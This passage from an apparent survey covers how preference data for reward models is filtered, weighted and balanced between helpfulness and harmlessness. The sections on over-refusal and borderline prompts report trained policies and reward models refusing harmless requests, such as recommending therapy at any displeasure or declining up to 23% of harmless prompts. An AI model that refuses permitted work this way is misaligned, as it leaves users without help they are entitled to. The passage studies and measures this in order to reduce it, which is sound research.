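- The prompt was "good" or "excellent".
- It was harder than "very easy".
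- FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
- The chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for Code-Preference-Pairs, to keep code from taking over.

This left 170,000 pairs. Policies trained on them did slightly better on average than those trained on the Tulu mixture, the best of the five original datasets, but were worse at following instructions. The filter had removed too many reasoning questions and requests for information. The researchers added 17,000 maths and coding pairs and then 3,000 pairs for information seeking and reasoning, accepting prompts of average quality. They call the final set UltraMix.

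| Policy | Before DPO | Tulu mixture | 170,000 pairs | 187,000 pairs | 190,000 pairs (UltraMix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.1 |

UltraMix also gave the best average for six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, even though it is 30% smaller than the Tulu mixture. The main comparison is with single datasets rather than an unfiltered pool of all five, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering and how much from combining sources. The last 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the data, raised Llama's average by 0.7 points. That is a large gain for so few pairs and may partly be due to chance.

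Developers should be careful about using this recipe for a reward model. The first filtered set contains only pairs that FsfairX already ranks the same way as the label, so a reward model trained on them would learn little about the cases FsfairX gets wrong. Biases that FsfairX shares with the labels would also pass the filter, as with Skywork's automatic filter.

### Learning a weight for every pair

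The filters and proportions described so far depend on somebody's guess about which pairs are useful. Driss and colleagues measure usefulness directly. They start with a small target set of trusted pairs that represent what the reward model should be good at. Each training pair i then gets a weight w_i in the loss,

weighted loss = sum over pairs i of w_i · (Bradley–Terry loss on pair i),

and the method looks for weights that make the trained model do well on the target set:

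1. Set every weight to 1 and train the reward model for a while.
2. Measure its loss on the target set.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more.
4. Lower the weights of pairs that increased the target loss, raise the weights of pairs that reduced it, and continue training.

The third step takes a gradient through the training process itself. The simplest case is a single small training step of size s. If g_i is the gradient of the loss on pair i and G is the gradient of the target loss, then

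change in target loss per unit of w_i ≈ −s · ⟨g_i, G⟩.

A pair is useful when it moves the model in the same direction as the target set would. But a pair's effect may only become clear many steps later, so Driss and colleagues usually calculate the gradient through 5% to 10% of a training run at a time. The method worked much worse with single steps. In several experiments, every update moved each pair's weight up or down by 0.1, so the weight of a pair that always looked harmful fell from 1 to 0 in ten updates.

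The main experiment used about 155,000 votes from Arena's visitors to train a half-billion-parameter reward model for science, maths and coding (STEM). The target set had 6,796 pairs from other datasets, labelled by qualified annotators or by whether the answer was correct, and the test set had another 6,796. With all votes weighted equally, the test loss was 0.6631, hardly better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Learned weights reduced it to 0.5572. The typical probability assigned to the preferred response rose from about 52% to 57%. Part of the gain may come from better-calibrated confidence rather than better ranking.

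The method also reduced the harm from bad data. Arena had flagged 10,000 votes as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate its rankings. Adding them to genuine votes could make the reward model worse, especially when there were few genuine votes. Learned weights restored performance in almost every mixture. The weights of the flagged votes fell during training, although the method had no information about which votes were flagged.

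Adding Gemini's labels to human votes also helped once the pairs were weighted, though it had not when every pair counted equally. The weighted combination outperformed even human votes alone with learned weights. Gemini's labels evidently contained useful information, but under equal weighting the less useful labels offset the benefit.

### Weighting compared with selection

Other methods also estimate how each pair affects a target set, but keep only the best-scoring pairs. Driss and colleagues tried three of these methods on the Arena votes with the STEM target.

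| Selection method | Test loss, keeping 10% | Test loss, keeping 90% | Shorter response preferred, in the 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |

In the same comparison, learned weights on the full set reached 0.578. Strict selection produced losses far worse than guessing, perhaps because it skewed the data toward short responses. Visitors preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of all pairs, but in 80.6% of the pairs that TracIn kept (last column). A reward model trained on that selection could easily learn that short answers are better. Filtering can therefore create a bias that the original pool did not have, so developers should check the length of the chosen responses before and after any filter.

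A fair test of weighting also has to compare it with other uses of the trusted pairs, such as adding them to the training data. Driss and colleagues tested both uses with 33,000 Arena votes and different numbers of STEM pairs. Keeping 250 STEM pairs as the target and training on the rest worked best every time, so the target set can apparently be quite small.

### Reusing the weights

Learning the weights takes a lot of compute because the reward model must be trained several times. On 77,000 votes, it took about 58 GPU-hours to get the test loss down to 0.635, even with a half-billion-parameter model. Doing this for every large model would be impractical.

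Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a general rule for weighting. The rule converts the prompt and the two responses into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content, joins them into a vector φ, and calculates

w = log( 1 + exp( a · φ + b ) ).

The weighting rule has only 4,609 parameters, however many pairs the dataset contains, and it did about as well as separate weights for every pair. The researchers learned it with the half-billion-parameter model on 45,000 votes and 5,000 STEM pairs, then used it unchanged to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It beat equal weights at every size. It also beat them on the full set of 155,000 votes, most of which were not used to learn the rule.

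Weights can also be chosen for a target other than loss on preference pairs. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues chose them so that the reward model's average scores would rank language models in the same order as Arena's visitors do. Across nine splits, the median rank correlation on held-out language models was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for preference loss, and 0.95 with weights chosen for the ranking. This is direct evidence of transfer to new language models, although the votes all came from one site, and ranking whole models is easier than ranking individual responses.

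### Somebody still has to choose the target

Learned weights replace many decisions about filters and proportions with one decision about the target set. The weights are then optimized for any bias in the target's labels. The STEM target, for example, includes HelpSteer3's code pairs, whose annotators considered comments and style as well as correctness. Optimizing for one field may also reduce accuracy in others. The main experiments test each set of weights only on the kind of data it was optimized for, so they don't show how the STEM weights would affect the scoring of personal letters, for example.

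The weights can overfit as well. With 3,000 votes on expert-level prompts as the target and the full 155,000 votes as the training set, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it while still lowering the target loss. Driss and colleagues used a separate set of 100 pairs to decide when to stop updating. A developer who took the target from a popular benchmark would get a high score on it without learning much about other uses.

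Developers who choose proportions by hand still have to make this decision. Liu and colleagues favoured maths and code because they wanted to improve those abilities, and Djuhera and colleagues added pairs after seeing which benchmark scores had dropped. Both groups had a target in mind but never wrote it down as a set of examples that someone else could inspect or replace. A few hundred carefully labelled pairs, drawn from the prompts and responses that the reward model will score in use, would make a better target than any public benchmark.

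## How much harmlessness data should there be beside helpfulness data?

A general assistant has to decline some requests, so its reward model needs preference pairs about such requests. These pairs often conflict with the rest of the data, because the preferred response to an ordinary request usually does what the user asked, while the preferred response to a request for help with a phishing site usually declines. The reward model gives each response only one score, so the proportions of the two kinds of pair could determine which behaviour it rewards.

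### A reward model that ignores the prompt

Suppose every pair contains one response that complies and one that declines, and that declining wins 90% of the harmlessness pairs and 10% of the helpfulness pairs. A reward model that ignores the prompt can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. If a share h of the pairs concerns harmlessness, the share of all comparisons that declining wins is

0.9 · h + 0.1 · (1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8 · h,

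and the Bradley–Terry loss sets the bonus for declining to the log odds of that share. In a half-and-half mix the bonus is zero, so the model learns nothing about declining. With 70% harmlessness pairs the bonus is 0.66, and the model scores a refusal higher for every request, even one for a bread recipe. It then ranks 90% of harmlessness pairs correctly but only 10% of helpfulness pairs. No ratio raises the average of the two above 50%.

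A model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones avoids this. With perfect recognition, it learns a bonus of 2.20 for declining harmful requests and a penalty of 2.20 for declining harmless ones, whatever the ratio. The last two columns of the table show results for a model that recognizes each kind of request 90% of the time.

| Share of harmlessness pairs | Bonus for declining: prompt ignored | 90% recognition: prompt looks harmful | 90% recognition: prompt looks ordinary |
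|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.52 | 0 | −2.09 |
| 30% | −0.66 | 1.02 | −1.85 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.52 | −1.52 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 1.85 | −1.02 |
| 90% | 1.52 | 2.09 | 0 |

This model favours the right behaviour in both groups when harmlessness pairs make up between 10% and 90% of the data. With 70% recognition, the range narrows to between 30% and 70%. The ratio therefore matters less when a reward model is better at recognizing harmful requests.

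### Anthropic's mixtures

Bai and colleagues first tested the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness data in 2022. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on test pairs of the other kind. Accuracy would have been around 50% if the two standards were unrelated, so they must often conflict. Models trained on a mixture could do well on both.

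Larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their accuracy dropped steeply only when nearly all the data was of one type, while the accuracy of smaller models peaked more distinctly in the middle. In a second test, Bai and colleagues multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by a constant. Raising the constant from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for the largest model.

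They explain this by proposing that the reward models may first classify the request and then score the response by the standard that applies, and that larger models classify better. Another experiment suggests that the classification is fairly easy. They built a detector from a language model's internal activations on helpfulness prompts alone. With the largest model, it separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.85. Adding ten examples of harmful prompts raised this to 0.94. But workers wrote these harmful prompts to provoke the model, and requests in ordinary use can be much harder to classify.

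Small models seem to keep helpfulness and harmlessness less separate. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, on the harmless half, and on both. They tested models from SmolLM2, a family of small open models, on held-out pairs of the kind each was trained on. The model trained on both halves was less accurate than the average of the two trained on one half, by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. Their GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

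Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons most active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists shared about half of these neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off neurons specific to one quality lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Copying the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model from one specialist or the other tended to move its results on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions. At this model size, then, the two standards appear to compete for the same parts of the network.

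### Llama 2's two reward models

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. They argued that a single model would have to pick the better response and also distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones.

Each model still trained on some of the other's data. The safety model trained on 90% safety data, from Meta and the harmless half of HH-RLHF, and 10% helpfulness data, which was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. In Meta's safety data, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and a safe response was preferred over an unsafe one in only 18%. A simple rule about declining therefore could not have settled most of these comparisons. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness pairs, along with samples of its safety pairs and of open datasets.

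| Test pairs | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Each model did best on its own subject. The helpfulness model came within 4 points of the safety model on both safety tests, whereas the safety model trailed by 7 and almost 17 points on the helpfulness tests. The helpfulness model's broader mixture therefore lowered its safety scores only a little, which weakens the case for having two models.

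For PPO, Touvron and colleagues used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. Harmful requests therefore still have to be recognized when there are two reward models, partly through the tags and the threshold.

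### One score for both

Single reward models can now do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. RMB has a separate best-of-N test for each, in which the model must score the best response above several worse ones. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, which Liu and colleagues trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, scores 82.3% on helpfulness and 82.8% on harmlessness. These results don't show which ratio of harmlessness to helpfulness data is best.

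The share of harmlessness data can apparently be small. About 8% of Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 pairs came from WildGuardMix, yet reward models trained on that set beat those trained on the Tulu mixture in RewardBench 2's safety domain. The 572 corrected labels in WildReward also had a large effect, improving results on harmful prompts but worsening them on harmless ones. A few hundred pairs can matter a lot when the rest of the data doesn't teach a model when to decline.

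### Policies that refuse too much

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Bai and colleagues encountered it early on, when many of their policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

They traced the problem to an imbalance in training. A policy can earn a very good harmlessness score by saying it can't answer, which only requires recognizing that a request is harmful. Being helpful is harder to learn. One policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

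Anthropic's collection method made this worse. Workers trying to provoke harmful answers chose the *more harmful* of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but after the first turn the comparisons contained few good responses to harmful requests, such as explanations of why a request is harmful. More of these comparisons would not have helped. Bai and colleagues recommend having workers choose the better response instead, although some workers in an early trial found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful answer.

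As a partial fix, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Developers have to choose this ratio separately from the one in the reward model's training data. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with about a tenth of the harmless ones drawn from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that tend to trigger needless refusals.

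### Recent experiments on the amount

The 2025 and 2026 experiments that vary the amount of safety data measure only policies, not reward models. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples and trained policies with DPO. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 judging whether responses were safe.

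| Safety examples | Share of the mixture | Safe responses, WildChat | Safe responses, hard prompts from a search app | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 80.6% | 53.8% | 67.3 |
| 20,000 | 7% | 90.3% | 70.9% | 67.3 |
| 60,000 | 19% | 95.2% | 77.6% | 59.8 |
| 14,000, sorted, with a modified DPO | 5% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 67.9 |

The first 20,000 examples made the policy safer without lowering its general score. Another 40,000 improved safety by less and lowered the general score by 7.5 points. Tan and colleagues call that score "helpfulness", but it comes from tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, so the drop may reflect lost ability as well as extra refusals.

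For the last row, they sorted the safety data by the source of the risk and used 10,000 examples with explicitly harmful content, 3,000 with malicious intent but no such content, and 1,000 with both. Training on this smaller set gave much better results on the hard prompts, but the training algorithm also changed, so the sorting may not explain all of the improvement.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) measured refusals directly in policies trained to imitate example answers. When the examples were all refusals, three of the five models declined more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step. Adding helpful examples made the models selective again, but the ratio had to be tuned for each model. At the chosen settings, they declined about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts but also 14% to 23% of harmless ones. The researchers tried only three to six mixtures per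 model and did not fully equalize the amount of training, so the results don't support a general rule.

The 2022 experiment is still the most direct evidence on the ratio for reward models. Large models' performance varied little across the middle range of ratios, which suggests that the exact proportion matters less than having enough helpfulness pairs and enough harmlessness pairs.

### Borderline prompts

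"How do I kill a process on my computer?" contains an alarming word but is harmless. A reward model that has seen such words only in harmful requests may score a refusal higher. XSTest, a set of test prompts, covers this case by combining harmless requests that sound dangerous with requests that a model should refuse. Tanwar and Atanasova report these average accuracies for their reward models:

| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer |
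|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness pairs only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness pairs only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The mixed models did worse on the prompts they should answer, even though HH-RLHF has nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness one. On two other sets of requests that a model should refuse, they preferred the refusal only 31% and 42% of the time. They were therefore too cautious with some prompts and too permissive with others. Changing the ratio would reduce one kind of error and probably increase the other. These models are small, and larger ones would presumably recognize more of the prompts correctly.

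Preference pairs from both sides of the line between harmful and safe prompts address both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from Nvidia, describes safety data of this kind for a reward model. For harmful prompts, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For safe prompts, the chosen response is a safe answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal. A reward model can't fit both kinds of pair by always favoring or always penalizing refusals, because a refusal can be the chosen response to a harmful prompt but is always the rejected response to a safe one.

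Five open models write the responses, but Nvidia uses prompt templates to produce the unnecessary refusals. If these refusals have distinctive wording, a reward model could learn to penalize that wording without learning when a refusal is wrong. Testing the reward model on refusals from ordinary policies would show whether this happened.

### Labelling the two qualities separately

In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so developers can decide later how to weigh them. A single label can't record that one response is more helpful but less harmless than the other.

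*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) shows why this matters with responses to two harmful requests, scored separately for each quality.

| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| A senator's home address | Declines | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| Help with a phishing site | Declines and offers legitimate help | 11.81 | 12.31 |
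| Help with a phishing site | Declines only | −5.06 | 18.50 |

A harmlessness label alone would favour the bare refusal in both cases. For the phishing request, this would train a reward model to penalise an offer of legitimate help. Adding the two scores with equal weight favours declining to give the address and, for the phishing request, offering the legitimate alternative. These preferences hold whenever harmlessness has between about 0.22 and 2.7 times the weight of helpfulness, so the weights need not be exact. Discarding every pair on which the two labels disagree would remove both comparisons.

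Separate labels can still produce an overcautious policy. Safe-RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then trains a policy to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a new method, which trains policies on each quality separately and adds the resulting weight changes to a base model, so that a developer can adjust the balance without further training. With Mistral 7B, GPT-4o rated the Safe-RLHF policy 8.5 for harmlessness but only 3.4 for helpfulness, and rated the new method's policy 7.4 and 5.0. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were much closer. These results are for policies, not reward models.

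Reward model accuracy also depends on which prompts receive each label. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models that take the quality to judge, helpfulness or harmlessness, as an extra input. They used a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels that also rate the helpful half for harmlessness and the harmless half for helpfulness. When the training data had only helpfulness labels for the helpful half and harmlessness labels for the harmless half, as in the original dataset, accuracy on the swapped combinations was just under 55%. It rose as the training data included more of those combinations.

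Every training set had equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so the ratio can't explain the improvement. To improve, the models needed training data that applied each standard to both ordinary and harmful requests. A developer with a small budget for extra labels could therefore spend it on judging some ordinary requests for harmlessness and some harmful ones for helpfulness.
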